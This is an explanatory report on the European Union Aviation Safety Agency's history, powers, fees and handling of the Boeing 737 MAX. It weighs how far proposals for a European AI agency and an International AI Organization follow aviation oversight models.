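# The European Union Aviation Safety Agency as a template for AI oversight bodies

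## How EASA pools national authority over aviation safety

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs on behalf of all EU member states and checks how their national regulators apply EU aviation rules. It is based in Cologne and began work in 2003, when it took over tasks that each country's aviation regulator had previously done itself. Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland also take part but have no vote on its board.

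People designing oversight for AI might look at an aviation agency mostly because airliners and general-purpose AI models pose a similar administrative problem. A handful of companies in a handful of countries make large airliners, people fly in them almost everywhere, and few governments employ enough engineers to examine a new design from scratch. Much the same is true of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, from writing software to summarising medical records. Other companies can build such a model into many different products, so its developer cannot foresee every use.

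EASA pools the authority of several countries in one agency and certifies products, including aircraft. It does not certify countries, though it inspects their regulators and reports its findings to the European Commission, the EU's executive. AI proposals that draw on aviation usually name another body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets aviation standards and audits how countries oversee aviation but does not certify aircraft. The comparison also tends to conflate pooling authority, certifying countries, and certifying products.

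### The Joint Aviation Authorities and the move to an agency

Before EASA, European regulators cooperated through the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA). The JAA began in 1970 with common design codes for large aeroplanes and engines, which multinational manufacturers such as Airbus needed. From 1987 it extended its work to operations, maintenance and licensing. It agreed common requirements but had no power to impose them. According to FlightGlobal, it had to form a Dutch company to employ its office cleaners because it did not exist in law as an independent body.

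A JAA team could examine a new design once for all the members, so they already shared much of the technical work. But as GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness* explains, the JAA could then issue only a recommendation, and each member state used it to decide whether to issue its own type certificate. A type certificate is the official approval of an aircraft design, which the maker gets by showing that the design meets set safety requirements.

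EASA says national regulators interpreted the harmonised standards differently, which made regulation less efficient and raised companies' costs. An agency's view of its predecessor, here the JAA, deserves some caution, but the Commission had made related complaints before EASA existed. In its proposal for the agency, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)595* (2000), the Commission objected that every general JAA rule had to go through a second round of law-making in the EU, which interested parties used to reopen settled points. It added that JAA drafts often conflicted with EU obligations. The Commission considered the drafts satisfactory on safety but objected to delay and patchy rules in an air transport market that the EU had been opening to competition since 1988.

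Governments first tried to create the new body by treaty. In July 1998 the Council, where member states' ministers meet, authorised negotiations with the other JAA countries. Officials drafted a convention for an international organisation, which would have needed its own court. The Commission came to doubt that the convention would take effect, because some states would have had to change their constitutions, and the European Parliament and national parliaments might not have accepted such a broad delegation of power. Ratajczyk (2014) notes in *Regional aviation safety organisations* that the case law of the EU's Court of Justice was also an obstacle. Under it, the EU could probably have let an outside body take individual decisions, but not adopt general rules that apply directly. The inability to adopt such rules was the JAA's main defect, and a treaty body would have kept it.

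In June 2000 the ministers chose an EU agency as the most workable option. The Parliament and the Council created it by regulation in July 2002, and it began operating on 28 September 2003. FlightGlobal reported that it initially covered only certification, airworthiness and maintenance. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) closed in 2009. The agency route worked because the EU already had a legislature, a court and laws that bind directly in every member state. A group of countries without these would need a treaty.

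### Who does what under the 2018 regulation

EASA's present powers come from *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, which divides the work between EASA, the national authorities and the Commission. Under Article 77, EASA carries out, on behalf of the member states, the design-certification duties that the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, places on each of them. Under Article 67, its certificates are valid in every member state "without further requirements or evaluation". The states still hold these duties under international law, and Ratajczyk records that each one notified ICAO that EASA now acts as its representative.

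The Commission centralised design certification because it regarded whether a design meets the requirements as a purely technical judgment, which EU law allows an agency to make. It also expected a single certifier to produce more uniform results than detailed technical rules would. The memorandum on EU Monitor left the approval of individual aircraft and the licensing of pilots with national administrations, to use their expertise and stay close to the industry.

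Most oversight of operators remains national. Under Article 62, the authority of the country where a company has its principal place of business is responsible for it, unless the regulation gives the task to another body. That authority certifies and inspects airlines and can suspend their certificates, under common EU rules. EASA deals directly with many organisations outside the EU, such as foreign repair stations and pilot schools, and authorises foreign airlines that fly into the EU.

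Because a certificate from a lax authority is valid in every member state, each state has an interest in how well the others do their work. Article 85 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* therefore requires EASA to inspect the national authorities. Within the limits of national law, its inspectors may demand documents and explanations and enter premises. EASA reports the results to the Commission.

EASA cannot simply take over a failing national authority. If serious deficiencies persist and endanger safety, Article 66 provides for a temporary assistance programme, which the country carries out while remaining responsible. If the country concludes that the programme cannot go as planned, it must hand the affected tasks to EASA or another member state, or find another remedy. The Commission has a stronger power over individual certificates. On EASA's recommendation, it can require a country to act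 against a certificate holder that no longer meets the rules, and the certificate then loses its EU-wide recognition until the Commission is satisfied.

Countries can also choose to transfer work beyond the tasks that the regulation assigns to EASA outright. Article 64 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* lets a member state ask EASA or another member state to take on any or all of its certification, oversight and enforcement. EASA may accept only if it considers that it has the resources, and the country may take the work back at any time. Under Article 65, a company with a substantial share of its staff and facilities in other member states can ask for EASA as its regulator. Either EASA or the national authority concerned can block the request by explaining within 180 days that the change would harm its ability to do its job. An authority that needs less help can borrow inspectors from a shared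 pool. It directs and pays for their work, and may pass the cost on to the company.

EASA drafts binding general rules but does not enact them. It sends opinions to the Commission, which adopts the detailed rules and may not change their technical content without first coordinating with EASA. This limit on EASA's power comes from the Meroni doctrine, a line of Court of Justice case law from the 1950s, under which EU institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers to an agency but not wide discretion. EASA has more influence than this limit suggests, because it adopts certification specifications, which are detailed design standards, on its own authority. These are formally non-binding, but Ratajczyk argues that some of them have the force of law in practice, since EASA notifies each applicant of the specifications for its product, which then bind that applicant.

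EASA can suspend or revoke a certificate it has issued, but only the Commission, at EASA's request, can fine the holder under Article 84 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*. The Commission can fine a holder up to 4% of its annual income or turnover, and only where other measures would be inadequate or disproportionate. A company that disputes an EASA decision appeals first to a board within the agency and then to the Court of Justice.

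### One design, from application to airworthiness orders

A European manufacturer planning a new long-haul airliner of more than 150 tonnes applies to EASA, which checks that the company is eligible and puts together a team of experts. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes the four steps that follow.

The manufacturer presents the project, and EASA establishes the certification basis, which consists of the safety and environmental requirements in force on the date of application. This gives the manufacturer a known target for a long development. EASA can prescribe special conditions for design features that the standing specifications do not cover well, such as machine-learning components, for which it has proposed separate rules. Where a design cannot meet the intent of a specification, EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* allows the agency to accept mitigating factors that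 still achieve the safety objective.

Next the manufacturer proposes a certification programme, which states how it will demonstrate compliance with each requirement and needs EASA's acceptance. EASA also decides its "level of involvement", meaning how much of the manufacturer's evidence its own experts will examine. They check only part of it and concentrate on the areas where EASA sees the most risk, so a system that nobody has flagged as risky can get less attention than it needs.

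Demonstrating compliance takes the longest. The manufacturer tests the structure against bird strikes and fatigue, runs simulations, flies test aircraft and analyses the engines, controls and electrical systems. EASA's experts review documents in Cologne and witness some of the tests. For large aircraft, the time limit is five years, which EASA may extend. If EASA is satisfied with the evidence, it closes the investigation and issues the type certificate.

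The manufacturer pays for this through annual fees. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* (2025) sets the fee for an application in this weight class at €2,885,540 for each twelve-month cycle, compared with €10,360 for a balloon. At 2026 rates, a five-year project would cost about €14.4 million in fees.

After certification, national authorities approve the individual aircraft built to the design, while EASA stays responsible for the design. If a defect emerges, EASA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that covers every aircraft of the type. A directive may require an inspection or a modification, or it may ground the whole fleet. Ratajczyk cites EASA's grounding of all Dassault Falcon 7X business jets in May 2011, pending the investigation of an incident.

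### Staff and money

In 2000 the Commission expected the agency to need about 150 people and, once fully running, some €28.7 million a year. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) provides for 700 posts, 106 contract staff and 24 seconded national experts, with a total budget of €259.1 million. The agency has taken on many more tasks since 2003, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is relevant to anyone costing a new regulator from its founding plan.

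Industry fees and charges supply €171.3 million of the 2026 budget, or 66%. The EU subsidy supplies €45.2 million, about 17%, and most of the rest is a budgetary correction. Fees let the agency hire as applications grow without needing more taxpayer money, but they also tie its income to the companies it regulates. But the agency's finances still need work. In EASA's annual report, *CAAR 2024* (2025), the chair of the management board wrote that the work on financial sustainability was unfinished and that new tariffs would be needed in 2025. Those tariffs now apply, and the 2026 budget puts income from fees and charges 22% above the 2025 estimate.

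Even at this size, EASA outsources some certification and oversight tasks to national authorities and accredited outside bodies, and a June 2026 board decision set aside extra money for this (EASA, 2026). The agency therefore relies on national regulators for some of its technical work while also inspecting them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

EASA validates US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certificates for American designs under an agreement between the EU and the United States. It relies partly on the FAA's checks, and the European Commission notes in the fees regulation that this reduces the work. The Boeing 737 MAX is a difficult case for this arrangement.

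The MAX was a new version of an airliner that first flew in 1967, and Boeing had it certified as a change to the existing type. Larger engines, mounted further forward, altered its handling. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used data from only one sensor at a time. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and EASA validated the certificate later that month. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, false sensor readings had triggered MCAS repeatedly.

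Boeing's own engineers had done much of the FAA's checking. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to find, on its behalf, that a design complies. There is a sensible reason for this, since the people who built a system usually understand it best, and EASA too leaves the demonstration to the applicant. But the FAA still has to know what it has delegated. During development Boeing gave MCAS more power over the tail and extended it to low-speed flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that included EASA, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In a January 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets pilot training requirements. (A jury acquitted one of the two of fraud in 2022.)

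EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It issued an airworthiness directive for European aircraft and a separate safety directive for foreign airlines flying into Europe. Earlier that day, several countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom (then still an EU member), had closed their airspace to the aircraft. Article 70 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* lets member states take such immediate action, subject to review by EASA and the Commission.

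EASA then declined to rely on the FAA's assessment of the repair. In April 2019 it gave the FAA its conditions: EASA itself had to approve Boeing's design changes, complete its own broader review, and consider both accidents sufficiently understood, and pilots had to be adequately trained. Its review covered MCAS, the wider flight control system, and how crews cope when parts of that system fail. EASA's test pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020.

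The FAA lifted its grounding order on the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020. EASA followed ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021. It required new flight-control software, wiring changes, revised manuals and new training for every MAX pilot. Unlike the FAA, EASA allowed crews to silence a persistent false stall warning and barred the use of the autopilot for certain high-precision landings.

EASA relied on the FAA when it validated the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and the FAA had relied on Boeing, so Europe's approval rested in part on the manufacturer's own account of its software. A regulator that accepts a foreign certificate also accepts whatever the foreign regulator has delegated, and it needs to know how much that is. To withdraw its trust, EASA needed the legal power to ground the aircraft and enough engineers and test pilots to review it for almost two years. Most EU countries would probably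 have struggled to supply these alone, which is an argument for pooling. But EASA already had these powers and a large specialist staff in 2017, and it still did not look closely enough at the system that later failed.

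## Proposals for a European AI agency, and how far they follow EASA

An AI agency modeled on EASA would be a legal body separate from the European Commission, with its own staff and budget. It would examine AI products before sale, issue approvals valid in every member state, and inspect the national regulators that handle the remaining work. The EU has no such agency. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), is part of the Commission.

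The AI Office differs from EASA on all these points. As Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), the Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, so it has no legal personality. Its staff and money come from the Commission. EASA gets two-thirds of its budget from industry, but the Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to pay fees, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel notes in *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026).

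A developer does not need the AI Office's approval before selling a model. If the model poses systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public security, the developer must evaluate it and reduce those risks. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The AI Office is in a stronger position on fines than EASA because it is part of the Commission, while EASA has to ask the Commission to impose them.

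National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems (finished products such as hiring tools, with or without a general-purpose model inside). The AI Office supports these authorities but does not inspect them the way EASA inspects national aviation regulators. National governments send representatives to the European AI Board, which only advises and coordinates.

### The proposals since 2017

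The European Parliament called for an EU agency for robotics and AI in 2017. The Commission saw no need for one and set up an expert group instead, as Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) recount in *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence*.

SHERPA, an EU-funded research project, proposed an independent AI agency in a November 2020 briefing, *A European Agency for AI*. The agency would advise EU institutions and national authorities, suggest limits on harmful uses of AI, set benchmarks for enforcement and run a risk alert system. It would also write criteria for conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets its legal requirements) and monitor how others applied them, but SHERPA did not propose that it certify products itself. The briefing based the agency's structure on existing EU agencies in general and did not name EASA.

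*Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) describes four roles for a European AI agency without choosing between them. The agency could coordinate the member states' work, analyse AI developments, develop policy, or investigate whether companies and public bodies follow the rules. The investigative role is closest to EASA's. In one version, the agency would check that the outside bodies assessing AI products all apply equally high standards, much as EASA checks national authorities. Stix left enforcement powers outside the paper's scope. The paper's examples of European bodies include the European Data Protection Board and the Court of Auditors, but not EASA.

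Stahl and colleagues developed the SHERPA proposal further, so the two proposals do not count as independent support for an agency. They revised it after consulting a stakeholder board, a small focus group and ten experts. Their agency would have legal personality and a management board appointed by the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It would mainly advise and could not make rules. They studied the EU's agencies for energy regulation, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, along with its two data protection bodies. They did not name EASA either; the "EASO" among their suggested partners was the EU's asylum office. Their agency would resemble EASA in one respect, because countries outside the EU could take part if they had an agreement with the EU and applied its AI rules.

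The idea came closest to becoming law during the negotiations on the AI Act, when leading members of the Parliament proposed an AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff. *MEPs Push for New Office to Enforce the EU's AI Rulebook* (PYMNTS) described the proposal as little short of a new EU agency and noted that conservative members had resisted an agency in the past. DIGITAL SME, an association of small digital companies, backed the plan in *The case for an EU AI Agency*. The final Act kept the name "AI Office" but placed the office inside the Commission.

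In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024), Novelli, Hacker and colleagues compared putting the EU's AI work in a Commission department, an arm's-length agency, or a combination of the two. They preferred the combination, with a department working alongside one or more agencies, because they thought it balanced the strengths and weaknesses of the other two options. Their comparison does not mention EASA or specify the powers an agency would need.

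In *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, Pavlidis (2025) asked whether the EU still needed a stronger agency now that it had the AI Office. He argued that one could make policy more coherent, improve risk assessment and help with international cooperation, and that it would also serve the EU's aim of technological sovereignty (depending less on foreign technology). The abstract names no existing agency as a template and does not specify whether the new one would approve AI models.

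Few proposals seem to name EASA. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) cites EASA's web page on aircraft certification alongside several FAA pages, but it is about who should test advanced AI, not about a European agency. The agencies proposed by SHERPA, by Stix, and by Stahl and colleagues resemble EASA more in legal form than in powers. None of these agencies would itself approve AI products before sale, whereas product approval is the core of EASA's work.

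### The case for an agency

Supporters of a European AI agency argue that expertise is scarce, that national enforcement is uneven, and that the Commission is open to political pressure. These arguments support different kinds of agency.

Judging AI takes technical, legal and ethical knowledge, and Stahl and colleagues suggest that it would help to bring these together in one body. Stix adds that a regulator without its own computing power and testing facilities has to rely on others to tell it what is technically possible, and they can then shape the rules in their own interest. The FAA was in a similar position when it relied on Boeing's account of the 737 MAX software. Bruegel also cites a study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries that found a positive link between an agency's size and the quality of its work. But pooling expertise does not require an agency, since the AI Office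 already does it for general-purpose models with help from a panel of independent scientists.

The evidence of uneven national enforcement is stronger. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their AI authorities and contact points. According to Marcelin, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 states in March 2026. The Blavatnik School of Government, in *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, counted nine countries that had officially designated their authorities by early 2026. France planned to involve 14 bodies, while Poland was building a single new one.

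EU legislators cited these delays, along with missing technical standards, when they postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems. The requirements now apply from December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The delays are a good argument for something like EASA's inspections of national authorities, but that argument hardly applies to general-purpose models, which the Commission alone supervises.

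Only the argument about political pressure is a reason for a body outside the Commission. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy, and Bruegel argues that fear of American retaliation could lead it to treat American companies leniently. In July 2021, for example, the Commission suspended work on a digital levy after US pressure. Bruegel also warns that the Commission might punish foreign companies to try to make Europe less dependent on them.

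Bruegel concedes that there is no evidence so far that the Commission has misapplied its digital laws, though a failure to investigate is hard to prove. Bruegel bases its case on research in other fields. One study of American banks found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. Work on competition authorities suggests that independence improves enforcement only when governments actually give up control. By that standard EASA is an imperfect model, since it relies on the Commission to adopt binding rules and impose fines.

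### Why Bruegel would wait

Bruegel takes two financial regulators as its models. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) directly supervises credit rating agencies, among others. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which the EU established in 2024, will directly supervise 40 financial groups. Both can investigate companies and fine them without going through the Commission or national regulators, and companies can challenge their decisions before the EU's Court of Justice.

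Bruegel uses a simple game to show what independence could achieve. When the EU enforces its rules against an American company, the EU gains *B* and the United States loses *L*. A trade war would cost the EU *D*, which is larger than *B*. If Washington credibly commits to retaliate, enforcement leaves the EU with *B* − *D*, a negative amount, so the Commission does better by backing down. If an independent agency enforces the rules regardless, the threat cannot change the decision, and carrying it out only adds to America's losses. The game leaves out Washington's option of pressing EU legislators to change the rules.

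Even so, Bruegel recommends an agency only for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It expects the law's obligations to stay fairly stable and thinks the political pressure is greatest there because the law affects free speech.

Bruegel considers the AI Act too unsettled for enforcement to move to an independent agency. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no provisions on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council added them in a hurry after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In November 2025, before the Act had fully taken effect, the Commission proposed further amendments. While the law keeps changing, Bruegel argues, the Commission needs its enforcement staff in-house, because people who have worked on real cases help to write better rules. If they moved to an agency, the Commission would lose that expertise, and the agency might have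 little say over new legislation. For now, Bruegel thinks these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of independence, but it leaves open the possibility of an agency once the rules are stable.

EU legislators adopted the amendments in July 2026, which supports Bruegel's point about instability. Its point about expertise is weaker against an agency that, like EASA, drafts detailed rules for the Commission, because the agency could use its experience in writing them. Bruegel does not discuss this arrangement. The arrangement would only partly answer Bruegel, since the changes it cites were to the Act itself, and the Commission would still have to propose such changes.

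An AI agency would take years to build. Bruegel expects AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, to take about four years from its founding to become fully operational, with slightly more than 400 staff. The AI Act requires an assessment in 2029 of whether enforcement needs an EU agency. If legislators waited for that assessment, the agency would probably not be fully operational before the mid-2030s.

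### What EU law would let an agency decide

The Meroni doctrine, which keeps EASA from enacting binding general rules, would also limit an AI agency's powers. It comes from a 1958 judgment under the treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. The judgment allowed delegation only under close supervision and ruled out delegating broad discretion over policy.

The Court of Justice relaxed this limit in 2014, when it rejected the United Kingdom's challenge to ESMA's power to restrict short selling (a way of betting that prices will fall) in an emergency. On Bruegel's reading, an agency may now exercise some discretion, especially in tasks that need technical expertise, if the law sets objective criteria and specific conditions and courts can review the agency's decisions. Bruegel sees further confirmation in AMLA's power to select high-risk institutions and fine them,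 but legislators granted that power, and the Court has the final say on what the treaties allow.

EASA fits within even the older, stricter version because it judges designs against requirements set in advance. When it sets special conditions or accepts mitigating factors, it still works towards safety objectives that others have set.

Much of an AI agency's work would be technical in the same sense, including running tests, inspecting records, checking compliance and establishing whether a model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. But the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and Novelli and colleagues expect developers to contest such designations, possibly as far as the Court of Justice. According to Bruegel, choosing which models to supervise and judging whether a developer has done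 enough about systemic risks both involve discretion.

Bruegel considers the Meroni risk lower for the AI Act than for the EU's law on the market power of large digital platforms, because enforcing the Act largely means checking that products comply with rules. Approving models before sale would be harder to defend. An aircraft certifier can point to a requirement that a wing has failed to meet, but an agency that refused to approve a model because it seemed too dangerous, without an agreed limit on danger, would be making policy. Legislators would first have to set a limit that tests can check. Otherwise, it would be legally safer for the agency to give a technical opinion and the Commission to decide, as EASA and the Commission already do with aviation rules.

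### The July 2026 amendments

The EU expanded the AI Office's role instead of creating an agency. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems, in addition to its work on models. The AI Office is responsible for a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises a hiring tool that a company builds on its own model, but a national authority generally supervises the same tool if it is built on another company's model. Exceptions leave several areas to national authorities, including law enforcement and AI in certain regulated products.

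For the systems in its remit, the AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and order the company to explain how a system works. It can also make a company's promises binding, impose fines, and charge companies that do not cooperate daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, which must say within four months whether it will.

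*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* also gives the AI Office a limited role in approving systems before sale. Where a high-risk system in its remit needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for having it tested before it reaches the market. The Commission must hand the testing to notified bodies, which are organisations that national authorities have designated to assess products, and the developer pays them directly. This will probably affect mainly biometric systems, such as facial recognition, because the Act requires few other systems in the AI Office's remit to have an outside assessment. The testing requirement does not cover general-purpose models.

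The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind these changes, also covered *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, which gives EASA its powers. The adopted text still amends that regulation. New paragraphs in seven articles require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. Legislators described this as a technical correction to an earlier amendment and said it should not interfere with aviation's existing authorities. EASA therefore remains responsible for certifying an aircraft that contains such a component and gains no role in supervising general-purpose models.

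## Certifying countries instead of companies

ICAO checks how countries oversee aviation and leaves the approval of aircraft to national authorities and EASA. Some proposals for global AI governance would divide the work in the same way. An international body would examine each country's regulator, and the regulator would examine the companies. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the international body needs far fewer engineers than it would if it tested products itself, and governments do not have to open their leading companies to foreign inspectors. But the international body has to trust national regulators to know what those companies are doing.

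### How ICAO's standards gain force

ICAO sets minimum standards for its 193 member countries, but it cannot fine a country or ground its aircraft. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a country that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. Jianyun Huang, a Chinese scholar of international law, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that this duty, rather than sanctions, led almost every country to adopt the standards because it let governments see who complied.

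ICAO also audits its members. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the auditors look at five areas of regulation, including a country's aviation laws, and three areas of practice, including licensing and the correction of safety problems. ICAO publishes each country's level of compliance and can declare a "significant safety concern" if a country seems unable to oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services properly. Other countries may then help fix the problem. After an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials on site, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore hosted donated courses.

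Countries with large aviation markets impose the penalties. The FAA's International Aviation Safety Assessment rates national regulators, not individual airlines, against ICAO standards. If a regulator fails, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from the US, though the effect is often milder. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing US flights but could not add new ones until the rating was restored in September 2023.

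The EU judges both countries and airlines. Since 2006 the European Commission has kept a list of airlines that may not fly to the EU. It can ban a single airline, or every airline under a national authority it considers too weak. EASA and national experts advise the Commission. Separately, EASA authorises foreign airlines individually to fly to the EU, checking whether each one meets ICAO standards. It may look more closely at an airline if its country has a poor record.

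China recognises foreign aircraft and crew certificates only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum. All these rules are forms of conditional market access, in which a country lets in foreign products or operators only if they, or the authorities that oversee them, meet a standard.

Huang's explanation leaves out these restrictions, while Trager and colleagues treat them as the most important factor. Both pressures act on the same countries at the same time, so adoption rates alone cannot show which matters more. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, as evidence that agreements work better when they are linked to trade. But most of the treaties that did well in that review were about trade and finance. In other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice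 that seemed to help. The review is therefore stronger evidence for enforcement in general than for import bans.

### The proposed International AI Organization

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) compares four possible kinds of international body. One would build scientific consensus, one would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one would widen access to AI, and one would carry out safety research. Trager, a co-author, then developed the standard-setting option in detail with a group that included some of the same people.

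Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) for civilian AI, which they define as everything except systems built under direct state authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. They start with civilian AI because private companies build most of the leading models and arms control is slow.

Countries with advanced AI industries first set up regulators under national law and help other countries do the same. The IAIO then works with these regulators on minimum standards and certifies each country that has adopted the standards in its own law and can enforce them. The organisation would probably judge a country's ability to enforce them partly by results, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body against money laundering, does with its eleven expected outcomes.

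Certification matters because members bar imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. A carmaker that designed its cars with a model trained in an uncertified country could lose access to every member's market, even if the cars contained no AI. Members may also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. They could still refuse these exports to a certified country for other reasons.

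In the stronger version, a country must write these bans into its own law before the IAIO will certify it. Enforcement normally requires governments to act together, and each usually prefers to leave punishing a rule-breaker to someone else. Under this condition, a government that stopped enforcing the bans would risk its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets, so members would have to act together to avoid enforcement.

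The paper acknowledges that this version would be harder to launch. If a key market left, others might follow, and the scheme could fall back to voluntary bans or collapse. Losing access to the members' markets is a serious threat only if those markets are large, so a small founding group would have little leverage.

For the standards themselves, Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system with illustrative thresholds. A certified country would license:

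- the development and deployment of models trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, a tenth of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk
- companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power
- data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips, and the companies that run them.

A developer would have to describe its training data, methods and hardware to the national regulator before building the model. The developer or an outside party would assess the risks, and the regulator could check that training had run on the declared hardware. Data centres would have to account for the chips they bought, report customers who trained frontier models, and turn away unlicensed developers.

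Certifying countries instead of companies still requires someone to judge individual models. The scheme gives that work to national regulators, and it depends on whether anyone can test a model against a standard.

### What the proposal takes from aviation

Trager and colleagues name three organisations as models: ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which audits how countries apply shipping rules. The practices they take from aviation are audits of national oversight against minimum standards, help for countries that fall short, and enforcement through access to national markets. They also suggest that a leading AI country could run its own assessments of other countries, as the FAA does.

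The paper never mentions EASA. EU aviation law appears only in a footnote, which cites *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* as similar to the Chinese rule on foreign certificates. Anyone who cites the paper in support of an EASA for AI is therefore crediting it with a proposal it does not make.

The IAIO would also go further than ICAO, which audits countries and publishes the results but does not issue a certificate that determines whether a country may trade. The FAA and the Commission each make that judgment for their own markets, and they can disagree. The IAIO would make one judgment for all its members. FATF is a closer precedent because it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, though Trager and colleagues describe these lists as only a version of certification.

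The part of the plan closest to EASA is an optional service in which the IAIO would monitor companies for countries that could not afford their own technical regulator. EU countries can similarly transfer oversight to EASA, and the arguments for doing so are the same: shared staff, lower costs and more uniform checks. But EASA can revoke its own certificates, while the IAIO would only do the technical work and the country would keep the power to penalise companies.

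Trager and colleagues suggest that countries using the IAIO's monitoring service might be cheaper to certify. That is probably true, but the IAIO would then be certifying an oversight system that it partly ran. They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who said that a lift inspection done by the owner of the house would lack credibility. The same objection applies to the IAIO if the same staff handle monitoring and certification, and it may still apply if separate staff do.

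### Whether the same incentives would work for AI

Powerful countries largely agree on what they want from aviation safety. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true of AI, where the permanent members of the UN Security Council have partly conflicting interests. A government might use the IAIO to learn about a rival's companies, for example. They propose reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while keeping seats for other countries. They also note that these powers share some interests, such as preventing catastrophes and keeping dangerous capabilities from smaller actors.

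If a global agreement proved impossible, like-minded countries could start without the rest. That would be quicker, and members would trust each other more with sensitive information. But a group that included the United States and not China, or the reverse, would leave out one of the two countries whose companies most need oversight. The import ban would then look much like an ordinary trade measure against a rival, and the rival could respond by forming its own group and issuing its own certificates.

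Aviation is also easier to regulate because an airliner has to land somewhere, and an official can see which airline operates it and refuse it permission to land. A trained model is a file that people can copy exactly and send over the internet, and running it takes far less computing power than training it. Customers can also use a model on a server abroad without importing anything physical.

The supply-chain rule is even harder to enforce, because a component designed with an uncertified model may look the same as any other. Trager and colleagues accept that software is difficult to control and expect export controls to develop further. They also mention ways to mark digital files and the tracking that forestry certifiers use for timber. These methods could work reasonably well on large companies, which keep records and have assets to lose, but would do little about someone who downloads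 a model anonymously.

Chips are easier to control because they are physical, only one user can have them at a time, and few companies make the most advanced ones. The export restrictions therefore look more workable than the import ban, although they affect the building of new models much more than the use of existing ones.

This weakness matters in trade law too. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably be lawful, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow exceptions for safety and security and favour measures based on international standards. A ban might still have to pass a necessity test, which considers how much it contributes to its goal and whether a less restrictive option is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect the bans to pass as long as they reduce the risks effectively. A ban that kept out cars but let through downloaded models would be harder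 to defend as effective.

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. The proposal covers only areas where countries already agree on minimum rules, and it identifies threats to public safety as the most likely area. Governments would settle the organisation's structure first, within six months of a global summit, while working on the standards in parallel. The proposal cites the Chicago Convention as a precedent, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in 1944. But aviation was already an established industry by then, and governments may hesitate to accept automatic trade bans before they know what the standards will require.

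Keeping the standards current would also be a problem. In the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an expert group with leaders in Beijing and Cambridge contrasts international negotiations, which take years, with AI systems that change in months or weeks. If better algorithms made training ten times more efficient, a developer could use 10^24 operations to build what had previously taken 10^25, and a fixed licensing threshold would miss models it was meant to cover.

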